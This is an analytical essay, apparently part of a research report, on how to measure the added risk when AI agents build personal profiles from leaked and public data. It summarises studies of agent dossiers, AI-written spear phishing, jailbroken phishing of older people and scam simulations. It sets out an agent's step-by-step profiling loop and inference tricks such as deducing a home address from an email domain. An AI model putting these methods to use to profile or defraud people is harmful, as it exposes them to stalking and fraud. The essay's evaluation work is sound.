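The reports also cannot show what would have happened without the model. Anthropic's September report defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and assesses this by speed, scale and depth. But it does not include a comparable attacker who worked without AI. Without that comparison, its claim that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier remains a judgement, though it may well be right. The claim is more convincing for the break-ins at 17 organisations than for the ransom amounts, since a criminal who has a company's accounts can look up its income without help.

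Nearly everyone who publishes on this subject has something to gain. Security companies sell protection, and the one that told Самусенко to expect more AI-assisted extortion also recommended its own product for classifying files. Anthropic benefits from appearing vigilant, though it also has a reason not to publicize that criminals find its models useful. The reports may still be true, but agreement among several vendors is weaker evidence than it seems, particularly when, as with TITAN, they are all repeating the same advertisement.

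## Building a full profile of one person

A stalker or fraudster who has already chosen a victim wants everything about that person, wherever it is, unlike a gang that sorts a stolen archive to find anyone worth threatening. Private investigators have long compiled such profiles by hand for paying clients. AI agents, which are language models that can run searches and act on the results, now do much of this work.

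Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, describe an agent of this kind. It starts with a person's name and employer and works in rounds. In each round, the language model:

1. writes new searches, based on the facts it already has and the gaps it sees in them;
2. scores a short preview of each result for relevance, novelty and likely value, and opens only the promising pages;
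3. checks that each page is about the target and not a namesake;
4. adds new facts to the profile, updates old ones and deletes any that the page refutes;
5. looks for conclusions that follow from several facts together, and uses them to plan the next round.

A lookup service returns whatever matches an identifier. This agent can also follow a clue that is not an identifier and discard an earlier conclusion.

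Suppose such an agent had Marta Lindqvist's three leaks and access to the web. It would link her work record to her running times through the shop's order list, as a lookup service would. It might then find a local running club that lists her as a member and meets at a lake on weekday evenings. Her runs probably start at the lake, so the agent should delete its earlier guess that they start at her front door. The web search would make the profile longer and more accurate without any new leak.

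### Three investigators and an agent

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with professional investigators. Both had to answer intrusive questions about volunteers' family, relationships and location. The agent matched the professionals at an eighteenth of the cost.

*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать* (2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, reports that researchers hired three private investigators at an average of 72 dollars an hour and set 88 questions about seven volunteers.

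| Who answered | Average cost per volunteer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, in about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

There were between 12 and 13 questions per volunteer, so each correct answer cost about 41 dollars from an investigator and a little over 2 dollars from the agent. Raising the agent's budget from 16 to 70 dollars produced about three more correct answers per volunteer, at roughly 19 dollars each. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

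The investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources, all of which they would do in their ordinary work. A criminal who wants to profile thousands of strangers would not do these things either. The sample of seven volunteers is also small, so one person with an unusually revealing online history could shift the scores.

However, the researchers let the investigators use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services. The eighteenfold saving therefore measures the effect of replacing the person with an agent, not uplift. Most of the saving is wages, since four hours at 72 dollars an hour comes to 288 dollars, almost exactly what an investigation cost.

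### What volunteers thought of their dossiers

The researchers also had the agent write open-ended dossiers on about 140 volunteers. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about 100 dollars each. The 89 volunteers who read their dossiers in full and rated them gave an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. About 80% saw at least one fact they had considered very hard to find.

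The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier. That would cost about 2,200 dollars at the investigators' hourly rate. But the volunteers were not investigators, and reading a secret about themselves may have led some to overestimate the work involved. More than a third of the people profiled did not complete the review, and those with dull or badly wrong dossiers may have been more likely to drop out.

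Some findings came from combining facts. In one dossier, the agent listed when the volunteer's past and present relationships had begun and ended, and the dates overlapped. The volunteer confirmed an infidelity "I thought was well hidden". Neither relationship was a secret, so this finding would pass the added-association test that officials use for classified compilations. Other findings depended more on reading a single clue closely. The agent worked out one volunteer's home address because the family's email domain was an abbreviation of the street and house number. An evaluator measuring aggregation uplift would count the infidelity but probably not the address.

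Nearly every volunteer (97%) found at least one error. This is compatible with a score of 8.2 because some error is almost inevitable in a long dossier. When the researchers checked material on 20 volunteers in detail, they found that about 3% of statements were false, and they could not settle another 2%. At a 3% error rate, a dossier of 115 statements would have a 97% chance of containing a false one if errors were independent.

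According to 爱范儿, 13% of the agent's false statements could have done serious harm. In a hypothetical dossier of 400 statements, 12 of them false, that would be one or two. In one of the less serious errors, the agent thought a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat belonged to the volunteer's sister. A fraudster who messaged that page would lose only a few minutes. But the agent also wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. That error may do much more damage, because readers tend to believe a false claim that appears among hundreds of true ones.

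One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false details online, including a different birth year, a different home town and an imaginary girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent noted in the dossier that the volunteer was deliberately obscuring information. Checking whether the girlfriend existed used an extra 5% of the budget. We can't draw much from one person, but the result suggests that a made-up birthday in a shop's customer table would hinder an agent less than it would hinder software that compares two records field by field.

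### Whether the agent used breach data

The agent had no access to closed government or company systems, and Paleka and colleagues describe its sources as ones "that anyone can query online". These included more than ordinary websites. SecurityLab reports that the agent used commercial databases, including services for searching past leaks. 爱范儿 mentions lookup services that anyone can buy but doesn't specify what they held.

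The agent had access to leak services, so the experiment did not test public data alone. It also does not show how much leaked data helped, because neither account reports how often the agent consulted leaked records or which answers came from them. Leaks might explain a large part of the 78% or none of it. The investigators had paid databases too, so they may also have used leaked records. Running the same agent on the same questions without the leak services would show what those services contributed.

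### Three tiers of information

Chen and colleagues sort personal information by how much work it takes to obtain. *Direct identifiable information*, such as an email address on a staff page, is stated outright. *Contextually inferred information* is implied but not stated by a single source. In their example, a blogger complains about a "hook turn", an Australian traffic manoeuvre, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A reader can conclude that the blogger lives in Melbourne and is middle-aged.

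*Aggregated mosaic information* appears in no single source. In another example, an anonymous user posts a conference's acceptance email with the personal details blacked out and says it is for their first paper. A second post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the user's city, which has only one university. The conference publishes its accepted papers with the authors' affiliations, so the agent can look for a first author from that university and learn the user's name.

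These tiers are useful for studying leaks because they separate inference from aggregation. A better reader can produce more second-tier information from a single file, but third-tier information requires several sources. In a survey of 60 people, participants rated the third tier a worse invasion of privacy than the second. They disagreed widely about whether investigating someone through public information is an invasion at all.

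Chen and colleagues tested the agent by profiling 30 consenting researchers, all first authors at a computer science conference. Human reviewers then checked every fact.

| Profiler | Facts per person | Share correct | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 |
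| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 |
| Agent using Qwen3 Coder | 19 | 78% | 2 |

The paper's summary reports over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under 3 dollars. Only the version using GPT-4o achieved both the accuracy and the speed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more accurate but took twice the stated time, and the other two models were well below 90%. All four models are old, so the table is more useful for comparing agents with ordinary chatbots than for judging what an attacker could do today.

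The agent found nearly eight times as many facts as ordinary search, at the same accuracy and in about the same time. Because both used the same model, the gain came from the agent's repeated searching and record-keeping. Testing a model through a plain chat window may therefore greatly understate what it can do inside a well-designed agent.

The comparison with people is less informative. The experts spent 18 minutes on each target and would presumably have found more in an afternoon. They made no mistakes, while the version using GPT-4.1 found more than six times as many facts, but about 21 of them were wrong. Nobody had a complete list of what could be found about each researcher, so the accuracy figures measure precision, and recall is unknown. Counting facts also gives a conference talk the same weight as the name of a child's school.

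### What each price pays for

*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) describes the system that builds the cheapest profiles, at about 16 cents per target. It reads people's social media, puts the stated facts into a standard form, and infers traits they never disclosed. The extracted facts had an F1 score of 97.3%, and the inferred traits scored 4.73 out of 5.

One hundred dollars is more than 600 times 16 cents, but that does not mean one team's method was 600 times as efficient.

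| Study | What the money paid for | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Casoria and Romano | Facts and traits from social media | About $0.16 |
| Chen and colleagues | A list of facts about a researcher from the open web | Under $3 |
| Paleka and colleagues, questions | Answers to 12 or 13 difficult questions | $16 to $70 |
| Paleka and colleagues, dossiers | A 12,800-word report on anything the agent could find | About $100 |

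Reading a few profile pages takes far less computing than following dozens of false leads. A researcher with a personal website is also cheaper to profile than someone with a common name and locked accounts. Even within one study, the cost of a correct answer rose from 2 dollars to about 19. Lermen and colleagues spent 1 to 4 dollars per person to name the owners of forum accounts, which would cover only the start of a dossier.

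None of these prices includes the attacker's later costs, such as checking the profile or talking to the victim. For mass fraud, the 16-cent profile may be more worrying than the full dossier. A criminal who wants to send convincing messages to a million people needs a name, an employer and a plausible pretext for each. Profiles at 16 cents would cost 160,000 dollars, while full dossiers would cost 100 million, though someone obsessed with a single victim could easily afford one.

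### From a profile to an approach

A profile does harm when someone acts on it. Criminals and spies were already acting on profiles without language models. Casoria and Romano list eight documented campaigns that began with research on social media. In some, North Korean hackers posed as recruiters to lure software developers and defence staff into fake job interviews that delivered malware. In others, criminals studied who worked where and then phoned company help desks.

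In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested whether a model could carry out every step of spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one recipient. Their tool researched each person online, wrote a profile and composed an email from it. They sent each of 101 volunteers one of four kinds of email and counted how many clicked the link.

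| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers and produced a wrong profile for 4%. Language models have improved much since then, so the result is best read as an early sign that AI could do both the research and the writing without a person.

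The matching 54% figures are imprecise, because with about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a 20-point gap between the AI and the experts. The difference between 12% and 54% is too large to be chance, but we cannot attribute all of it to the profiles, because the generic emails may also have been worse written or have used weaker pretexts. To isolate the value of the profile, the researchers would have needed to have the same model write emails to similar people without using profiles.

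In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers without using individual profiles. About 11% clicked, close to the 12% for generic emails in a trial a year earlier. This is weak evidence that good writing alone adds little, because the two trials used different people and different emails.

Someone who clicks a link also does not necessarily lose money. In a romance scam, the criminal may have to keep up a conversation for weeks. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) estimated what this would cost with AI agents in a simulated online environment. Medium-sized open models cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour, while very small models could not run one independently. The simulation does not establish how many real people would fall for the agents.

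Casoria and Romano came closer to measuring what a profile adds. Their system predicted how each participant would rank several personalised approaches, and its predictions matched the participants' rankings significantly better than chance. This suggests that a profile can help an attacker choose a pretext. But the participants ranked the approaches calmly, knowing they were written for a study, and may react differently to a real message that arrives when they are busy.

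These trials don't show how much of a profile an attacker needs. Someone trying to defraud Marta's employer might get most of the benefit from her job, her manager's name and her private phone number. Another 12,000 words about her schooldays could add almost nothing. If so, adding a second leak to the first increases the risk of fraud more than expanding two leaks into a full dossier. The full dossier may matter more for blackmail, because the agent might not find a useful secret until the end of its search.

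### What carries over to leaked records

Most of this evidence comes from information that people or organisations had put online. Breach data would make parts of the work easier. An agent that starts with a name has to rule out namesakes, and mistakes like the cat's page come from weak clues about which pages belong to whom. An email address or government identity number settles most of these cases. Searching indexed files by an exact identifier should also cost less than exploring the web, so the dollar figures above may be too high for an attacker whose leaked files contain the target's identifiers.

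Leaked data is also more private than what people post publicly. People choose much of what they post, whereas a clinic's records or a dating site's user table hold things they meant to tell one organisation. An agent may have to infer an illness from public hints, and could be wrong, but it could read the same fact directly in a leaked invoice. The leak therefore makes the harm greater but the model's contribution smaller, since a lookup service could find the same line.

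The ability to profile a person from web pages probably transfers to leaked emails and customer records, though a model would have to handle damaged files and missing column names. Chen and colleagues also asked five models about the researchers without letting them search, and four produced no correct facts. The agent's results therefore came from documents it found and read, not from its training data.

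Some leaked details become less useful to an attacker as they age. If 10% of people move house each year and 15% change jobs, then after six years a leaked address is still right for about 53% of people and a leaked employer for about 38%. If moves and job changes are independent, both are right for only 20%. Dates of birth and old diagnoses stay accurate. An agent with web access could use these permanent details to confirm who someone is, then look up where they work now. An old leak may therefore be more useful than its age suggests to an attacker who combines it with current public information.

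Cross-checking could also fail on leaked data in a way it rarely does on the open web, because leaked collections copy one another heavily. When a newspaper and a university page both name the same employer for someone, an agent has some reason to trust the claim. But an agent that finds the same wrong address in five leaked collections might treat it as confirmed five times, although all five copied one mistake. I know of no test of how well agents recognise such copying.

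The choice of volunteers most limits how well these findings generalize. Chen and colleagues chose researchers because so much reliable information about them is online, and call them a "worst-case" group. In Paleka and colleagues' study, the agent sometimes inferred time zones from the records that programmers leave when they save code, so at least some volunteers had left technical traces that most people do not. An agent limited to the public web would probably find less about an ordinary person.

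A person with no social media may still appear in several breaches, because they have accounts with shops, employers and clinics. Studies of willing volunteers are unlikely to include many people who are hiding from someone. A woman who has moved away from a violent partner might have a nearly empty public profile, but one leaked delivery address linked to her old phone number would be enough to put her in danger.

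## Choosing the outcome to measure

If an evaluator counts facts, the delivery address that puts a woman in danger counts as one, while a computer scientist's list of conference papers might count as thirty. The choice of outcome can therefore decide whether a model looks harmless or alarming. The table compares six possible outcomes, ranging from the model's behavior to people's losses.

| Outcome | What it captures | How it can mislead | Can anyone measure it ethically? |
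|---|---|---|---|
| Correct links | Whether the model joins records about the same person | A useless link counts as much as a dangerous one | Yes, with invented people or volunteers |
| Correct facts | How much the model finds out | Trivia can outnumber secrets | Yes, though volunteers' relatives have not consented |
| New associations | What combining the files adds | It leaves out secrets that one file states outright | Yes, most easily with invented people |
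| Cost per usable profile | Whether an attacker can afford to profile many people | It depends on what "usable" means, and prices soon go out of date | Yes |
| Success of a simulated attack | Whether a profile helps someone act | Volunteers may not behave like victims | Yes, if they consent and cannot lose anything |
| Expected loss | The harm itself | It rests on guesses, and a sum in money omits fear and humiliation | Only by calculation |

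Lermen and colleagues scored their system on correct links, which are convenient because each one is either right or wrong. But joining Marta Lindqvist's shop order to her employer's staff list reveals where a payroll manager lives, while joining it to another shop's order list may reveal only that she bought a second pair of shoes. Both count as one link, so the score treats them equally. Link scores are more useful for explaining a failure. If a model does not work out where the payroll manager lives, they show whether it missed the link or made the link but failed to infer her address from it.

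Cost per usable profile is the total spent on all attempts, divided by the number of profiles that meet a standard set in advance. If 100 attempts cost $16 each and 40 succeed, a usable profile costs $40. Refusals count as failed attempts. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agent using GPT-4o refused to profile 30% of its targets, compared with about 3% for the versions using Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The standard should depend on the attacker, because a fraudster may need an employer and a manager's name, while a stalker needs a current address.

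Simulated attacks come closer to measuring harm, and researchers can keep them mild. Chen and colleagues used an agent to profile 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, then used the profiles to write job offers, product recommendations and headlines for each person. Volunteers saw ten items at a time, half of them based on their profile, and picked the five they found most appealing without knowing which were which. The profile-based items received 87% to 90% of the votes against items written with no knowledge of the person, and 70% to 80% against items from an ordinary model that could search and reason. A share of 50% would mean no advantage. The second comparison is closer to measuring uplift, because an attacker could already use the ordinary model.

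Nobody in that test could lose money or a password, but liking a job offer doesn't show that someone would fall for it. The phishing trial by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues went further by recording real clicks. The romance-scam simulation in *Cheap Date?* involved no victims. In that simulation, the most advanced models' safeguards held, while medium-sized open models could be misused. An evaluator should therefore record refusals separately from capability, since a model that refuses to run a scam may still be capable of running one.

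### Ten trivial facts and one home address

Most of the facts that Chen and colleagues' agent found about researchers concerned their accomplishments and online presence. If one model finds ten prizes and another finds a home address, the first scores ten times higher on a simple count of facts. The count also depends on how the evaluator divides information, since "Studied physics in Lund from 2004 to 2008" could be one fact or four.

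Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by removing duplicates and vague entries by hand. This meant checking about 8,000 facts for one tool, so they limited the experiment to 30 people.

An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between types of information. With GPT-4.1, for example, the agent was 79% accurate overall, but its accuracy ranged from 21% to 100% across 17 categories of personal information. An attacker who needed something from the worst category would mostly get false answers. Measured accuracy may also depend on who checks the answers, since an outside reviewer may reject a true fact for lack of proof and a volunteer may accept a flattering mistake. The same model scored 92% when the 30 volunteers of varied backgrounds judged facts about themselves, but they were different people from the researchers in the first experiment, so the gap has more than one possible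 cause.

### Setting sensitivity weights

Weights can stop trivia from dominating the score, and one way to choose them is to ask the public. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, reused a January 2014 Pew Research Center survey that asked American adults to rate the sensitivity of sixteen kinds of information on a four-point scale. The researchers used only the 555 of 607 respondents who had rated all sixteen. They kept each person's answers separate, which is better than averaging them because people differ about what they want to keep private. However, they reduced the scale to "private" and "not private", so a mildly awkward fact counted the same as a very sensitive one.

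Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people to assume that a stranger was investigating them and to rate categories of information. This scenario is closer to an attack than Pew's general question, but the sample was small and about half of the study's main participants were academics.

Surveys measure how uncomfortable people would feel, which may differ from how much danger they would face. Most people might rate their medical history as more sensitive than their address, but a burglar needs the address. An evaluator could also ask fraud investigators and people who support stalking victims which details lead to harm.

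Weights should be assigned to the conclusion rather than to the items used to reach it. One of Chen and colleagues' volunteers had posted from cafés near work in one city, from another city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. From these posts, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly travel, where the family home was, and the volunteer's approximate wealth. Each post would have a weight near zero, and so would their sum, yet the volunteer was shocked by what the agent had inferred.

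With invented people, the evaluator can set the weights before any model sees the files:

1. List the harmful conclusions that the files support, such as "this payroll manager lives at this address", and name the attack that each would help.
2. Use the added-association test to separate conclusions that need several files from those that one file already reveals.
3. Weight each conclusion by the severity of the harm.
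4. Count the conclusions the model reaches correctly, and record false ones separately.

The test in the second step should filter only the score for aggregation uplift. A leaked clinic invoice that states a diagnosis fails the test but may be the most damaging item in the collection. It should count toward total harm but not toward aggregation uplift.

Suppose a trivial fact has a weight of 1 and a conclusion that exposes someone to physical danger has a weight of 50. The model that found the address now outscores the one that found ten prizes by 50 to 10. But a third model could outscore both by finding sixty prizes, a weakness of any score that adds up weights. The evaluator can avoid it by reporting the severe conclusions separately. Repeating the calculation with other weights also helps. If the models change places when the weight of the address falls from 50 to 20, the ranking reflects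 the evaluator's judgement at least as much as the models' abilities.

### When a target is worth attacking

A model can also raise the risk by making the same research cheaper, even if it finds nothing more. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research asked why most internet users escape harm each year despite weak defences. They answered that an attack on many people has to be profitable on average. A dog's name may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

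For an attacker who wants money, a target is worth attacking when

*p* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the attack succeeds, *V* is the gain if it does, and *c* is the cost of trying. Herley explains in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that *c* must include finding the victim and turning access into money, and that the gain must be an average over failures as well as successes.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of people targeted. Sending a phishing email to twice as many people costs hardly any more, so the attacker can profit even with a tiny success rate, whereas researching twice as many people by hand costs twice as much. Herley argues that such research pays only for unusually valuable victims whose value is visible in advance. By Herley's figure, wealth is so concentrated that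 fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, and the targeted attacker ignores nearly everyone else.

Attackers also have difficulty finding the few people worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to be profitable, they must find a clue about 500 times as common among good targets as among others. For comparison, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives figures for mammograms, which flag 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of only about 14.5.

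In an invented population of 1,000 people, ten are worth $500 each to an attacker, 190 are worth $40 and 800 are worth $2, where "worth" means *p* × *V*. Ten people are worth more than $284, the average cost of an investigator in Paleka and colleagues' comparison, and 200 are worth more than the $16 their agent needed to get the same share of answers right. If research is the only cost, replacing the investigator with the agent raises the number of viable targets from 10 to 200. The research is no more accurate than before, so an evaluator who measured only accuracy would report no change.

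The twentyfold rise assumes that the attacker already knows who the 200 are. The table shows what happens otherwise.

| Whom the attacker researches | Result at $284 each | Result at $16 each |
|---|---|---|
| Only the people worth more than the research costs | 10 people, $2,160 profit | 200 people, $9,400 profit |
| A shortlist of 300, containing 9 of the top ten and 171 of the next 190 | $73,620 loss | $6,780 profit |
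| Everyone | $269,800 loss | $1,800 loss |

Even at $16, researching everyone loses money. A rough shortlist is enough to make the research profitable, and an attacker can get one from breach data. For example, the staff list from Marta's employer labels her as a payroll manager. At $284, the same shortlist would be useless, because the attacker would waste too much money on people worth $2 or $40. Cheaper research therefore lets an attacker profit from a much less accurate shortlist.

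The multiplier depends on how many people are worth an amount between the two prices. If only two people were worth between $16 and $284, the number of viable targets would rise from 10 to 12. I know of no survey that estimates how this worth is distributed among breach victims, so an evaluator should publish results for several plausible distributions.

### Mass scams and the problem of cashing out

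Some evidence suggests that criminals would not bother with individual research even at $16. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, used data on two million attack signatures to argue that attackers delay developing new software exploits because of the large initial cost. A gang that earns enough from generic messages may similarly see no reason to start researching individuals. Simoiu, Zand and colleagues (2020), in *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware*, studied more than 1.2 billion attacks on Gmail users and found short-lived campaigns that looked indiscriminate.

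Neither result rules out profiling by AI. Allodi and colleagues studied software exploits, where the main expense comes before the first attack, whereas one person can build a profiling tool and sell it to many others. Simoiu and colleagues also found that the risk varied significantly with a person's demographics, location and email habits, so the mass campaigns were less random than they looked. Both studies describe how criminals behaved before AI agents made research cheap.

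Cashing out is a more serious obstacle. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves rely on money mules, who receive stolen money and forward it in a form the bank cannot recover. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before further ones start to bounce. Herley concluded that the difficulty of recruiting mules, not of stealing passwords, limited this kind of fraud. A gang that can cash out only ten accounts a month will choose the ten most valuable victims whether its research costs $284 or $16.

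Suppose each attack on the invented population requires another $100 for talking to the victim and moving the money. Replacing the investigator with an agent then cuts the total cost per attack from $384 to $116, but the 190 people worth $40 each are still unprofitable to attack, so the number of viable targets stays at ten.

AI may also reduce some of the other costs, as it did in the *Cheap Date?* simulation. If the $100 fell to $10, an attack would cost $26 and all 200 people would be worth attacking again. But if $30 of the $100 went to mules and AI cut only the other $70 by 90%, an attack would cost $53 and only the original ten would be worth attacking. Measuring the cost of a profile is therefore not enough to predict how many people criminals will attack.

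Some attacks don't need mules. A blackmail victim can pay in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment. A payroll clerk who believes a false request sends the money willingly. The limit Herley identified applies less to these crimes, which are also the ones that detailed profiles help most.

WeLiveSecurity's *AI-powered OSINT* (2026), published by the security vendor ESET, argues that AI has largely removed the research bottleneck and that everyone could now be a target, but it gives no measurements. In the invented population, 800 of the 1,000 people remain unprofitable to target when research costs $16. At 16 cents, the price of Casoria and Romano's social media profiles, all 1,000 would be profitable to target if contacting them cost almost nothing and the less detailed profiles worked as well. The vendor's claim is therefore plausible for cheap, automated fraud, but much less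 plausible for attacks that still need a person.

The break-even model also leaves out attackers who do not want money. Herley mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours taking over accounts and wiping devices but took no money directly. Under the model, they would have had no reason to attack because their financial gain was zero, and the same is true of a stalker.

Expected loss has to be based on what the victim loses, not what the attacker gains. It is the probability that someone attacks, times the probability that the attack succeeds, times the victim's loss. A simulated attack can help estimate the probability of success, but no ethical experiment can measure all three, because someone would have to suffer the loss. An evaluator can only calculate a range and explain the assumptions behind it.

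### Harm from false profiles

A false profile wastes $16 of a thief's money, but it can harm the person it describes much more, because whoever reads it may act on it. In 2015, activists from the Anonymous movement named alleged members of the Ku Klux Klan, and innocent people were smeared, according to a BBC News report that Casoria and Romano cite. No language model was involved, but a model that names people cheaply could make the same mistake more often.

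A profile can contain a false claim about the right person, such as the unfounded charge in Paleka and colleagues' study that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements. It can also attach true facts to the wrong person. If a model confuses two women named M. Lindqvist, a criminal looking for the one who manages payroll may turn up at the other woman's home. Checking the facts one at a time would not reveal the mix-up, because each fact might be true of one of the two women.

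Precision, the share of a model's identifications that are correct, doesn't by itself show how many people the model exposes or misidentifies. Suppose one model names the owners of 100 anonymous accounts and gets 95 right, while another names 400 and gets 300 right. The second model has lower precision, 75% against 95%, but it correctly exposes more people and also names the wrong person 100 times, against 5 for the first. The evaluator should report the numbers of correct and incorrect identifications.

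Subtracting errors from correct answers is even worse. A model that named 400 people and got 100 right would score minus 200. That would make it look as if the model had protected people, when it had exposed 100 and wrongly accused 300. A fraudster might well find the model useless, but a mob looking for someone to punish might not check whether the names were right.

False profiles also complicate research on real volunteers. One dossier in Paleka and colleagues' study described how a volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home. The volunteer had agreed to the investigation, but the father could not have, and a mistake about him would have harmed someone outside the study. Chen and colleagues helped some of their volunteers get the exposed pages removed in return for taking part. An evaluator who uses invented people can count every false accusation without making one against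 a real person.

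## Designing a controlled test of aggregation uplift

After choosing an outcome and creating fictional targets, an evaluator still has to show how much access to several leaks together improves a model's results. No published benchmark seems to do this with records that resemble breach data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, lists leakage through combined answers among the least-covered risks. Every benchmark in the survey tests a single kind of source, such as a database or an agent's memory.

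The closest experiment is in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025). They divided invented tables among several AI agents so that no table alone revealed a secret. For example, one agent might hold customers' names, another their purchases, and a third the health conditions linked to each product. When these agents had only a basic defence, an attacking agent that questioned them learned the secret in more than 60% of cases. But the attacker received a correct plan in advance and did not have to work out which tables to combine. Ordinary database software could also join tables that share customer numbers.

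A test of aggregation uplift would therefore have to be new. The design proposed here borrows from biology and cybersecurity trials of 2025 and 2026, and from the idea of *marginal* risk. Kapoor and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the risk of releasing a model openly should mean the risk it adds beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps of their analysis: specify the threat, examine the existing risk and defences, gather evidence of the marginal risk, judge how hard it is to defend against, and state the uncertainties. Here the threat is an attacker who already has several old leaks and a good lookup service.

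### Four conditions

The test varies two things. The attacker receives the leaks pooled (P), meaning all together, or separate (S), meaning one at a time with the findings then listed side by side. The attacker also works either with AI or with the best tools available without it (0). If Y is the outcome, aggregation uplift is

[Y(P,AI) − Y(S,AI)] − [Y(P,0) − Y(S,0)].

The first bracket is what pooling leaks adds for an attacker with AI, and the second is what it adds for an attacker with older tools. The second matters because a lookup service also finds more when it holds more leaks.

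Suppose the outcome is the share of 100 target facts that the attacker recovers.

| | Leaks pooled | Leaks separate | Gain from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Best tools without AI | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Gain from AI | 30 points | 10 points | **20 points** |

Total uplift on the pooled leaks is 30 points. Ten of those points appear even when the model sees one leak at a time, so they come from better reading of individual leaks. The other 20 are aggregation uplift. An evaluator who ran only the two pooled conditions could easily attribute all 30 to aggregation.

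In the separate conditions, the scorer must not combine findings for the attacker. If one finding says Marta Lindqvist is a payroll manager and another gives her address, the scorer can connect the two, but the attacker should get credit only if the attacker wrote down that connection.

Under this rule, an attacker with separate leaks needs a lucky guess to reach a conclusion that depends on two leaks. Suppose 40 of the 100 facts appear in a single leak and 60 need at least two. The scores in the table would arise if the model found 35 of the 40 in either condition and 25 of the 60 with the pooled leaks, while the older tools found 25 of the 40 and 5 of the 60. Aggregation uplift is then the 25 multi-leak facts the model found minus the 5 the older tools found, or 20 facts.

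The model may have found more because it had both files and could find connections between them, or because it recovered details such as an email address from a garbled row, which any script could then have matched. A fifth condition would separate these explanations. The model reads each leak in a fresh session and writes out tidy rows, which ordinary linkage software then joins. If this hybrid recovers 50% of the facts, ten points of the 20-point difference come from cleaner rows, and only the other ten require a model that sees the leaks together.

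The distinction affects what an attacker needs. Someone who uses a model to tidy leaked data can sell the result to people who never use AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly argues for studying how uplift works as well as whether it exists.

### Ceilings, floors and ratios

A test that is too easy can hide aggregation uplift or even make it negative. Suppose a model recovers 90% of the facts from separate leaks and 95% from pooled ones, while the older tools recover 60% and 70%. Aggregation uplift is then 5 − 10, or minus 5 points. The model may still be excellent at combining leaks, but pooling could add at most 10 points because the model had already recovered 90% of the facts without it.

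A test can also be too hard to measure uplift. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, about half of them with chatbots from 2025. Nearly everyone in both groups failed the harder challenges, so the trial could show very little about AI's effect on them. The same team then gave the challenges to AI agents from April 2026, which found them too easy and solved each one in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars altogether (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*).

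An evaluator should include target facts that vary widely in difficulty, and run a pilot to check that no condition scores close to 0% or 100%. The hardest facts should be beyond any current model, so that the test can still measure improvement in later models.

The comparison also depends on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or in points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing the score with AI by the score without it. In the first example, AI multiplies the separate score by 1.4 and the pooled score by 2, so better reading contributes a factor of 1.4 and aggregation the remaining factor of about 1.43. The two look almost equally important as ratios, although aggregation contributes twice as many points.

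Even the sign of aggregation uplift can depend on the scale. Suppose pooling raises the older tools' score from 5% to 10% and the model's from 40% to 60%. The model gains 15 more percentage points than the tools, so it benefits more on an additive scale. But pooling doubles the tools' score and multiplies the model's by only 1.5, so the model benefits less on a ratio scale.

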